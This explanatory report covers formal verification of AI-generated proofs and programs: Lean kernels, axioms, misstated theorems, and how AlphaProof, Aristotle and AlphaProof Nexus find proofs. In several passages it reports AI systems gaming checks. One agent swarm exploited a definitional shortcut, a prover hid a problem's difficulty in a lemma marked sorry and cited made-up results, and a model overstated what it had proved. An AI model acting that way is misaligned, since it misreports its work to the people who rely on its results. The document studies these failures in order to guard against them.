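# Machine-checked AI results in mathematics and software, 2024 to 2026, and what the checks support

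## What it means to release only machine-checked results

Formal verification uses software to check, by the rules of logic, whether a mathematical proof or a computer program is correct. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1960s, mostly with proofs and programs that people wrote. From about 2024, AI developers also began using it to check the output of language models. These models write proofs, programs and answers faster than anyone can read them, and some of the output contains errors that a quick reading misses. Several developers therefore release an output only if a separate piece of software accepts it. Such a rule is a formal gate. The AI system that produces the output is the generator, and the software that accepts or rejects it by formal rules is the checker.

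In mathematics, the checker is usually Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which theorems and proofs are written as code. For software, tools such as Dafny and Verus verify a program against a specification, a formal description of what the program must do. Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks in its Bedrock service, which apply related but less strict methods to chatbot answers.

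For a long time, the obstacle to releasing only machine-checked results in mathematics was labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years. He says autoformalization, in which an AI model translates ordinary mathematics into formal code, became practical in 2026.

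### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a while. But anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether the pair came from an expert, a lucky guess or a program full of errors.

Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Each step must apply one of a small number of rules, so a program can check the steps one at a time. Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that no algorithm can tell, for every statement, whether a proof exists, but an algorithm can always tell whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. The gap is also wide in practice. Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and theorems, has 2.5 million lines and has taken more than 700 contributors about nine years to write. One recent checker can check all of it in about 100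 seconds on eight threads, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

The generator need not be trustworthy, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, compare a formal proof to a certificate in cryptography, which a verifier can check without trusting whoever made it. The search for a proof can therefore be complicated and unreliable. A bad generator wastes time by missing proofs or submitting files that the checker rejects.

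Readers now have to trust the checker, which is itself a program and may have bugs. A second program could check the first, but it would need checking too. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, gives the standard answer, that the last tool in the chain has to be simple enough for people to inspect. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted result to be right, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to shrink it.

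The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, a proof-checking system, in 1968. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after him, if a small independent program can recheck its proofs. In practice, the system must write out the whole low-level proof, so that a sceptic who distrusts it can write a checker and run it on the proof.

Robin Milner took another route because his computer ran out of memory. His first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972), stored whole proofs on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor at Edinburgh, he decided to keep only the theorems and discard the steps, so he needed a way to stop users from simply declaring a theorem. His solution, which Gordon describes in *From LCF to HOL*, was to make "theorem" a protected data type that only a fixed set of functions, the axioms and inference rules of the logic, could create.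 Any proof-finding program, however convoluted, could obtain a theorem only through those rules. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that the two designs are alternatives, since LCF saves memory but leaves no certificate for an outsider to recheck. Lean, unlike LCF, does keep a certificate.

Proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, is the closest ancestor of a formal gate because it was designed to decide which programs to let in. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee wanted an operating system to run programs from untrusted sources safely. The receiver publishes a safety policy, the sender supplies a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the receiver checks the proof with a short validator before running the program. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if someone alters the program or the proof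 and validation still succeeds, the resulting program is still safe. The receiver has to trust only the validator and its own policy. The version described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* has a trusted base of under 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 8,000 lines in Lean's main checker.

### A small theorem in Lean

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013. The example below adapts one from Freer and Subramanian.

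```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : IsOdd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some natural number k with n = 2k + 1. In the second line, `IsOdd 3` is the formal statement, the theorem as written in code. The proof, which comes after the `:=` sign, supplies 1 as k. It then calls `decide`, a small proof-writing program (Lean users call these tactics), to show by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

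Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a piece of code has its declared type. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean first turns the text of a proof into a single object, the proof term, which a small component called the kernel then checks. Because the kernel checks the finished term, the tactics that help build it can be long, clever and buggy without adding to the code that must be trusted. If writing 2 instead of 1 makes a proof depend on 3 being equal to 5, Lean rejects the proof.

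Authors of long proofs need to leave gaps while they work, and for this Lean has the word `sorry`.

```lean
theorem four_is_odd : IsOdd 4 := sorry
```

This line compiles with a warning, although 4 is even. `sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and this one can be used to prove anything. Such gaps are easy to miss in large projects. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even when an earlier result it uses contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals these gaps by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems.

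For ordinary mathematics the list should contain at most three names. `propext` makes logically equivalent statements equal. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. Anyone who accepts Lean's logic with these axioms accepts a little more than standard set theory, though few mathematicians would worry about the difference. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory stays consistent when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set, are added.

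Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have no such kernel. The verifier translates a program and its specification into logical formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT solver such as Z3, a program that decides whether formulas with arithmetic and data types can be satisfied. To prove a formula, the verifier has the solver check whether any values satisfy its negation. If none do, the original formula holds. The solver usually returns a verdict rather than a proof term that a small kernel could recheck, so both the solver and the translation into formulas become part of the trusted base. One project can use both kinds of check. In the chip design of *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Lean's kernel checks the path from the specification to the generated design files, but a related kind of solver checks the remaining steps towards the circuit,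 because no general tool existed to bring the hardware language into Lean.

### Five arrangements

"Checked in Lean", or "formally verified", can describe any of the following.

- A check blocks release. Amazon ships no new version of Cedar, its language for access permissions, unless the Lean model, the proofs and the tests all pass, as Freer and Subramanian report.
- A check supplies a training reward. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its system for olympiad problems, on Lean's verdicts.
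- A proof file accompanies a result that someone had already found. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with a Lean version of the theorem, Hales notes.
- A file covers only part of a paper. One OpenAI paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found.
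- A detector labels an answer without blocking it. Bedrock's checks return findings, and the customer's application decides what to do with them, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

Only the Cedar rule is a formal gate, and there the generator is mostly a team of engineers. The same rule works when the generator is an AI or any other search program. In *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which reports new results in algebra, a search program marks its own finds as "valid", but the mark doesn't count until an official Lean judge accepts the file. The Lean project has a general tool for this, the comparator. Its settings, as listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, specify a file with the trusted statement, a file with the proposed solution, the theorems to compare and the axioms to permit. The Lean Language Reference recommends the comparator for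 every proof that may be "malicious", a category that includes all unreviewed AI-written proofs, whatever the generator's purpose.

Using a proof checker's results as a training reward improves a model but doesn't verify its later outputs. A model trained on feedback from Lean can still write a proof in English that no program has checked. AlphaProof was trained with Lean and also writes its proofs in Lean, so it falls under two of these headings.

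A complete proof file is equally good evidence for a theorem whether it was written before or after the discovery. But attaching files to some papers does not stop unchecked ones from being released. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, fewer than half of them with Lean code, and then withdrew three, none of which had code, over a sign error. A rule of releasing only machine-checked results would have held those three back, along with several hundred others that may well be correct. Of 290 results that did come with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always did, but a reader who sees a Lean file next to a paper could easily assume it.

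Amazon lets customers decide whether to use the detector as a gate by withholding any answer with a bad finding.

### From acceptance to truth

To get from "the checker accepted it" to "the announcement is true" takes five premises:

1. The checker accepted this artefact.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only what really follows by the rules.
3. The axioms and assumptions are acceptable.
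4. The formal statement means the informal claim.
5. The announcement claims no more than that.

So the announcement is true.

If a sound checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its axioms and assumptions. If those are acceptable, the formal statement is true. If it also means the same as the informal claim, then that claim is true, and so is any announcement that claims no more. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt at least one of its five premises, and each can fail while the other four hold.

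Suppose an AI agent writes a proof that 3 is odd with the wrong number in it, never runs Lean, and reports the theorem as verified. The theorem is stated correctly and Lean is sound, but no checker has accepted the proof. The theorem is still true. A failed premise removes the support for a conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

An unsound checker does more damage. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that every other statement follows from a false one. A single bug could therefore let a proof of `IsOdd 4` pass with a clean list of axioms. De Moura published two postmortems on kernel soundness bugs in August 2026, and Lean now ships with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs.

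For bad axioms, two lines are enough:

```lean
axiom next_is_odd : ∀ n, IsOdd n → IsOdd (n + 1)
theorem four_is_odd_too : IsOdd 4 := next_is_odd 3 three_is_odd
```

The kernel correctly accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom, but the axiom is false. Real cases are easier to defend. For example, the formal proof in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) takes two results from the literature as axioms and leaves large calculations to 25 small programs that run outside the kernel, so a reader must also trust those two results and Lean's compiler. The paper discloses this. A theorem's own statement can also contain assumptions, in the form "if A, then B", and `#print axioms` will not list them. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026), a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers, addresses this by giving separate verdicts for results verified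 unconditionally and results verified only on stated hypotheses.

Lean code can differ in meaning from the theorem it is meant to express, as in a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Xena. The Lean statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A generator could therefore submit a correct proof that the statement is false, and a sound kernel would accept it with no unusual axioms. A report that AI had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem would still be wrong, because the theorem covers only positive integers.

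Generators do find such openings. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a 2026 swarm of AI agents in which Lean accepted solutions to 34 of 71 tasks that used a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. Proof-carrying code had some protection against this because the receiver wrote the policy. Some current AI tools write or edit the theorem statement as well as the proof, so the untrusted party controls what it has to prove. The comparator restores the older division of labour if someone trustworthy writes the statement file.

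An announcement can also overstate a result, even when the code states the intended claim exactly. For example, someone might announce a checked proof that 3 is odd as "AI proves that primes are odd", which is false because 2 is prime and even. Wang saw a milder overstatement when the same language model worked on the papers with Lean but without KAPPA's procedure. It reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower statements than those in the papers. KAPPA compares each statement with the paper before any proving starts and fingerprints it afterwards to reveal any unannounced change of wording.

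## How AlphaProof and Aristotle find proofs that Lean accepts

Two of the best-known AI provers became prominent through the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students work on six hard problems. AlphaProof helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal level in 2024, and Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold a year later. Both write their proofs in Lean, which rejects invalid proofs, so their designers could let them guess freely.

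### Proof search as a game for one player

AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It treats theorem proving as a similar game (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A position consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, which a neural network writes as a line of text. Lean carries out the tactic and returns either a new position or an error.

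In this small example, P and Q are any two statements:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The known fact, h, is that P and Q both hold. The goal is the same statement in the other order. `constructor` splits this goal into two, Q and P, and each takes one more tactic to prove.

Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts, so the proof above scores −2 although it contains three tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over the more natural one of adding up all the branches because it encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

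The network has 3 billion parameters and does two jobs. It suggests tactics for the current position, and it estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search uses both to decide where to look next. In position s, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is higher when the rest of the proof looks shorter. It is about 0.91 for an estimated 10 remaining steps and 0.37 for 100. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics the search has rarely tried. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried tactic a in position s, N(s) is the total for all tactics in that position, and c(s) sets the weight of exploration. π is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. The supplement to Hubert and colleagues sets τ to 200, which makes π hardly matter to the bonus, since even a tactic with a probability of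 one in a thousand gets about 97% of the full amount. The network's probabilities mostly determine which tactics enter the tree. When a goal has split into parts, the search goes to the part that looks hardest, because proving the easy parts is useless if that one fails.

Some of AlphaProof's proofs are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 olympiad is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. AlphaProof used two tactics. One applies Mathlib's version of a standard inequality between two kinds of average, which implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The other calls `nlinarith`, a program that looks for proofs of inequalities, with a few hints. Lean accepts the proof, but a reader won't learn much from it about why the last inequality holds.

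While AlphaProof works on one goal, its software temporarily closes the others with a private axiom similar to `sorry`. A finished proof that still relied on this axiom would not establish the theorem. AlphaProof therefore writes every finished proof into an ordinary file with the complete theorem, runs standard Lean on it, and confirms that the proof uses only the three usual axioms. This final check decides whether the proof is accepted, and it does not rely on the network, the search or the customized Lean environment.

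### Eighty million practice problems

A prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas a Go program can play any number of games against itself from a single starting position. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them from ordinary language. It produced about 80 million formal statements from about 1 million problems, including many different translations of the same problem.

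Many of these translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right at the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt as reliably as any other. Mistranslations therefore do little harm in practice problems, though they would invalidate an announced result.

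DeepMind also used AlphaProof to improve the translator. Where experts had written a correct Lean version of a problem, AlphaProof tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to it. DeepMind added the translations that AlphaProof proved equivalent to the training data. This method formally checks whether a translation has the right meaning, but it works only if a correct formal statement already exists for comparison.

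AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 individual steps from human-written Mathlib proofs. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, came last and contributed most to its ability to find proofs. In this stage, a scheduler selects a statement, randomly assigns AlphaProof to prove or disprove it, and sets a limit on the search. If AlphaProof finds a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, its steps become training examples. Failed attempts are discarded. The scheduler returns most often to problems that AlphaProof solves on only some attempts, and it allows more search after each failure.

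Strictly speaking, the reward is the count of tactics, and the attempt ends when Lean accepts the proof. A proof therefore enters the training data as a success only if Lean has accepted it. A person or another language model grading proofs in English might accept a fluent mistake, and the prover would then learn to make more of them. The method required a lot of computing power. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), and the main round of reinforcement learning took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

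For the hardest problems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains further on these along with the original. Hubert and colleagues tested this method, called test-time training, on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. Ordinary search solved 43.7% of them with 12 TPU-hours per problem, and test-time training solved 58.3% with 500 TPU-days. With test-time training, AlphaProof solved about 20% of the combinatorics problems and more than 70% of the problems in both algebra and number theory. Nobody has to check the variants, because the final proof must still prove the original statement.

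### What AlphaProof did at the 2024 olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed all its settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, the two mathematicians who had agreed to judge the solutions, had told the team that they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems, and that translating them was a separate matter. After a day of trying, the experts still had no Lean version of problem 5.

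Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 is to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers, but a prover can't start until the formal statement includes an answer. Gemini, with access to Python, supplied 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. "All integers", for instance, fails quickly because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6, so most of the wrong answers to that problem remained when the full proof attempts began.

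Lean's check rules out wrong answers but not useless ones. For problem 1, "all α with the property in the question" is formally correct and trivial to prove. The check does not distinguish it from "the even integers", the answer the examiners wanted.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time training on each. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, and only five of them solved problem 6. AlphaProof did not solve the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. Problem 4 was geometry, and Mathlib lacked too many of the necessary concepts for the team to state such problems sensibly in Lean. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry, solved problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International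 Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

Lean checked three of the four solutions behind the silver-medal score, using problem statements that people had written in Lean. The fourth, in geometry, depended on AlphaGeometry 2's own engine. As a side experiment, DeepMind also ran the olympiad problems through its automatic translator, which correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. So the systems could perhaps have taken those three from English to finished proof, but confirming the translations would still have required someone who could read the Lean statements.

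### Aristotle drafts in English and proves in Lean

Aristotle makes much more use of ordinary language than AlphaProof. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best, Der and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a proof search, a system that drafts arguments and breaks them into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one), and a separate geometry solver.

Aristotle searches over Lean positions much as AlphaProof does, but its model, which had over 200 billion parameters at the olympiad, reasons in words before each step. A step can contain several tactics, with comments in English. The model's earlier hidden reasoning is not available to it later in a proof, but the comments remain in the file and serve as notes. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training, but later the reward for finding proofs was enough to make it continue. The search also merges positions that differ only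 superficially, and it can try to prove the negation of any single goal, which helps it abandon false goals early.

Around this search runs a loop:

1. A language model writes a proof of the theorem in ordinary language.
2. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean returns error messages for any statement that doesn't compile, and the model corrects it.

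The search then tries to prove the lemmas and use them to prove the theorem. If that fails, the model gets its list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, and it adds new lemmas. It may break a hard lemma into smaller pieces or abandon the whole strategy.

Achim and colleagues call this process noisy, and both the drafts and the translated lemmas usually contain mistakes. These mistakes are harmless as long as someone trustworthy has written the main statement, because Lean has checked every lemma that a finished proof uses. The main theorem is still proved even if a lemma differs from its version in the English draft.

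One draft proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 olympiad, which is about infinite sequences of positive integers, used "decreasing" to describe sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point. These are different properties, and the argument confused them. When Aristotle translated the draft into Lean, it kept the main idea and corrected the logic. A human grader could have missed the error, or noticed it and rejected a proof that was almost right.

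Aristotle also retrains while it works on a problem. It makes a round of attempts on the theorem and the lemmas, learns from the records of those attempts, and repeats. Its practice material comes from its own lemmas, while AlphaProof practices on variants that Gemini writes. When a search succeeds, Harmonic's software writes the proof to a self-contained Lean file, runs Lean on it, and checks the axioms, so its final check is almost the same as AlphaProof's.

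Harmonic also handles geometry separately, using a solver called Yuclid that builds on the approach of the first AlphaGeometry. Yuclid alternates between applying geometric rules, such as those for similar triangles, and solving systems of equations for angles and lengths. It runs outside Lean and is up to 500 times as fast as its predecessor.

### Gold medals with and without a formal gate

At the 2025 olympiad, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Harmonic's staff translated only the problem statements into Lean by hand, and the automatic loop produced the many lemmas in the proofs. When a problem asked for an unknown value, such as the constant 4 in problem 3, a language model with programming tools proposed candidates.

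Lean checked the solutions to problems 1, 3, 4 and 5. It is less clear whether Lean also checked the solution to problem 2, the geometry problem. Achim and colleagues say that Yuclid works outside Lean and that they still required a machine-verified solution, but in their bibliography they describe the public repository as holding "Lean statements and proofs for Problems 1–5". If the solution to problem 2 was verified outside Lean, the gold-medal score depends on two checkers, only one of which is Lean's kernel.

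OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level that year with systems that wrote their solutions in ordinary language for human judges, without a proof checker. OpenAI entered a general-purpose reasoning model, and Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training in mathematics. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also scored gold, with formal proofs. It writes a whole Lean proof at once and revises it until Lean accepts it, whereas Aristotle builds its proof step by step. None of these systems solved Problem 6, widely regarded as the hardest.

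AI systems did not need a formal checker to find olympiad proofs in 2025. DeepMind, which had entered a Lean system the year before, won a better medal with a system that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. This approach also avoids translation errors, because the judge reads the problem as the organizers wrote it and the solution in the same language. But it relies entirely on the judge, and Achim and colleagues argue that checking a complicated proof in ordinary language can be almost as hard as writing one. Expert judges can check solutions to six problems without great difficulty. Checking becomes much harder when a system produces hundreds of proofs of new results and few people know enough to judge any given one.

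### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

DeepMind moved on to such results with AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does almost everything. The user supplies a Lean file with the theorem, `sorry` in place of a proof, and markers around the parts that the model may change. The model edits the file, Lean returns error messages, and the model tries again. If a session fails, the model leaves a comment on what it learned for the next session. A separate program, SafeVerify, then compares any finished proof with the original theorem and checks for forbidden axioms, much as the comparator does.

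The full version adds a shared pool of unfinished proofs and lets the model call AlphaProof on smaller goals. Lean can't rank unfinished proofs because it only reports whether they compile and what is missing, so a cheaper Gemini model compares them, and the software turns the comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. The comparisons may well be wrong, but they affect only where the system searches next.

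DeepMind ran the full version on 353 open problems from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Volunteers and researchers had already written Lean statements of these problems in a public repository, Formal Conjectures. The system solved nine of these statements, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems in the collection, and two of the nine are variants of the main problem. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. In two cases, the first proof exposed an ambiguity about which notion of density was meant, and the system then proved the corrected version.

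One of these two, problem 125, concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question, open since 1996, was whether such sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large N. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they do not. For any positive share, however small, there is a very large N for which the sums make up less than that share. The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are close together relative to their size.

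A further test used 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). This time Gemini translated the conjectures, and the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms. A definition can pass this test and still go wrong later in the sequence, or the conjecture itself can be mistranslated. Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't rule out either error, so people reviewed the results. They confirmed 44 proofs of conjectures that Gemini had translated correctly and that nobody had proved before.

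Mathematicians also did much of the work before and after the search. Aarhus University reports that Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use the system, chose suitable problems, validated solutions and helped to write readable versions of the proofs. One problem came from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system first proved a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample, the team wrote the corresponding statement in Lean, and the system proved it.

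After the Erdős run, DeepMind gave the nine solved problems to the simple version, which has no pool and no AlphaProof, and it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but the simple one cost less on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own, in its basic search mode, solved none, and neither did the simple version with smaller Gemini models. The comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the simple one would have solved others. The quoted costs also leave out the 344 failures. Even so, these results suggest that a strong general model with access to Lean's error messages can now do without a specially trained prover. Lean's feedback matters as much as before, but the model now gets it as error messages while it works, whereas AlphaProof got most of its benefit from Lean during training.

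Other companies have built provers around Lean too, among them Axiom with AxiomProver.

### Can Aristotle hallucinate?

In *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, Harmonic credits Aristotle's reasoning with "provable accuracy" and says the same design supports code that "doesn't require human verification". Taken at face value, this is a guarantee that Aristotle won't hallucinate, or present false or invented material as fact, but whether the guarantee holds depends on what the user types in.

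If a user gives Aristotle the false Lean statement `IsOdd 4` from the previous section, its models might draft a confidently worded proof, but the final run of Lean would reject it. This assumes that Lean is sound and that the run uses the user's own statement with only the standard axioms. Under those assumptions, Harmonic's promise is justified for formal input. It does not cover the English comments in the file, which Lean ignores, and for programs it covers only what the specification requires.

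Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts. They found that the model often moved the entire difficulty of a problem into one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked that lemma `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other attempts, it left gaps for lemmas that it described as known results from the literature, but the team found that it had made them up. A false reference to a known theorem is easy to overlook in a paper written in ordinary language, but these attempts all still contained a `sorry`, so none of them counted as proofs.

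If the user types a question in English, Aristotle first has to translate it into Lean, and Lean can't catch a mistranslation, as the Fermat example in the previous section showed. Harmonic avoided this risk at the olympiad by having its staff write all the problem statements by hand, although Aristotle had a translator for its lemmas.

Recent figures suggest that this caution is still sensible. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested systems that translate theorems and their proofs into Lean, using 771 examples with no public Lean version. Its own system, also called AIProver, got the meaning right on 36.7% of them within four attempts and did better than Aristotle, though AIProver's developers made this comparison themselves. A system can also fail by producing no complete proof, so the failures were not necessarily all false claims. As an add-on, AIProver raised the score of Claude Code, Anthropic's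 programming agent, from 41.9% to 79.8%, so translation can improve quickly.

At 79.8%, about one example in five still has no faithful result. If all four attempts produce Lean files that compile, someone still has to pick the one that matches the user's question. When a user asks a question in ordinary language, Harmonic's guarantee therefore applies to a formal statement that Aristotle wrote, in a language the user may be unable to read.

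## Whether the formal statement says what the announcement says

Even a short formal statement can look right and be wrong. The misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first section comes from Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog. Apart from small changes in notation, it amounts to this:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Here ∀ means "for all", ℕ is the set of natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". Because Lean's natural numbers include 0, a refutation only has to put 0 for a, b and c, and 3 for n:

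```lean
theorem misstatement_is_false :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

Lean accepts the misstatement as well as its refutation, because a statement can be well-formed and still false. Adding the conditions 0 < a and 0 < b fixes the misstatement. No such condition is needed for c, which can't be 0 if a and b are positive.

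Buzzard's mistake makes the theorem false, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier does more harm, because a generator can prove the easier version without anything looking wrong.

### How statements go wrong

The paper on Google DeepMind's collection of Lean statements, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), classifies 291 errors that contributors had fixed. In 140 of them, the Lean code misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a condition or confusing "for all" with "there is". Another 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean represents mathematical objects, and nine from syntax such as a misplaced bracket. The other 39 came from the source itself, which had an unstated convention, a miscopied problem or a mathematical mistake.

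A wrong definition is easy to miss because the theorem that uses it can look correct. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, the polynomial 1 + x also has coefficients for x², x³ and all higher powers, and these are all 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" was true, whatever it claimed. Errors can also come from Lean's arithmetic on natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0, and 1 / 2 * 2 is also 0 because division rounds down. For rational numbers, the second expression is 1.

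Contradictory hypotheses have the same effect as a definition that nothing satisfies. This example uses the definition of an odd number from the first section:

```lean
theorem every_number_is_odd (n : Nat) (h : n < n) : IsOdd n :=
  absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

Despite its name, the theorem covers only numbers smaller than themselves, and no such numbers exist. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checkers that search for counterexamples and for empty statements like this one. Such tools can detect that two conditions conflict, but many other defects can be recognized only by someone who understands the intended theorem.

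A missing hypothesis usually makes a theorem false, as in the Fermat example, and the original author may have been the one who left it out. Ben Green's problem 58 implicitly concerns large values of a number N, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. Erdős asked in problem 978 whether f(n), for a polynomial f, is free of (k − 2)th powers for infinitely many n. Attempts to formalize the problem showed that it needed several more conditions, including that k is not a power of two.

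The remaining errors are hard to catch from the Lean code alone, because the theorem is true and its hypotheses make sense. The theorem may be an easier variant of the problem people wanted solved, or a correct partial result announced as a full solution.

### Aristotle and Erdős problem 124

On 30 November 2025, word spread that Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124 by itself, with a proof in Lean. In Nguyễn's (2025) forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Buzzard first asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement.

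The problem starts with a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is exactly 1. It asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. (Problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus settled, is about bases 3 and 4 alone, for which the fractions add up to only 5/6.)

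The argument depends on whether the sum may use d⁰, which is 1 for every base. If it may, the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that every positive whole number is a sum of numbers on a list if the list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it.

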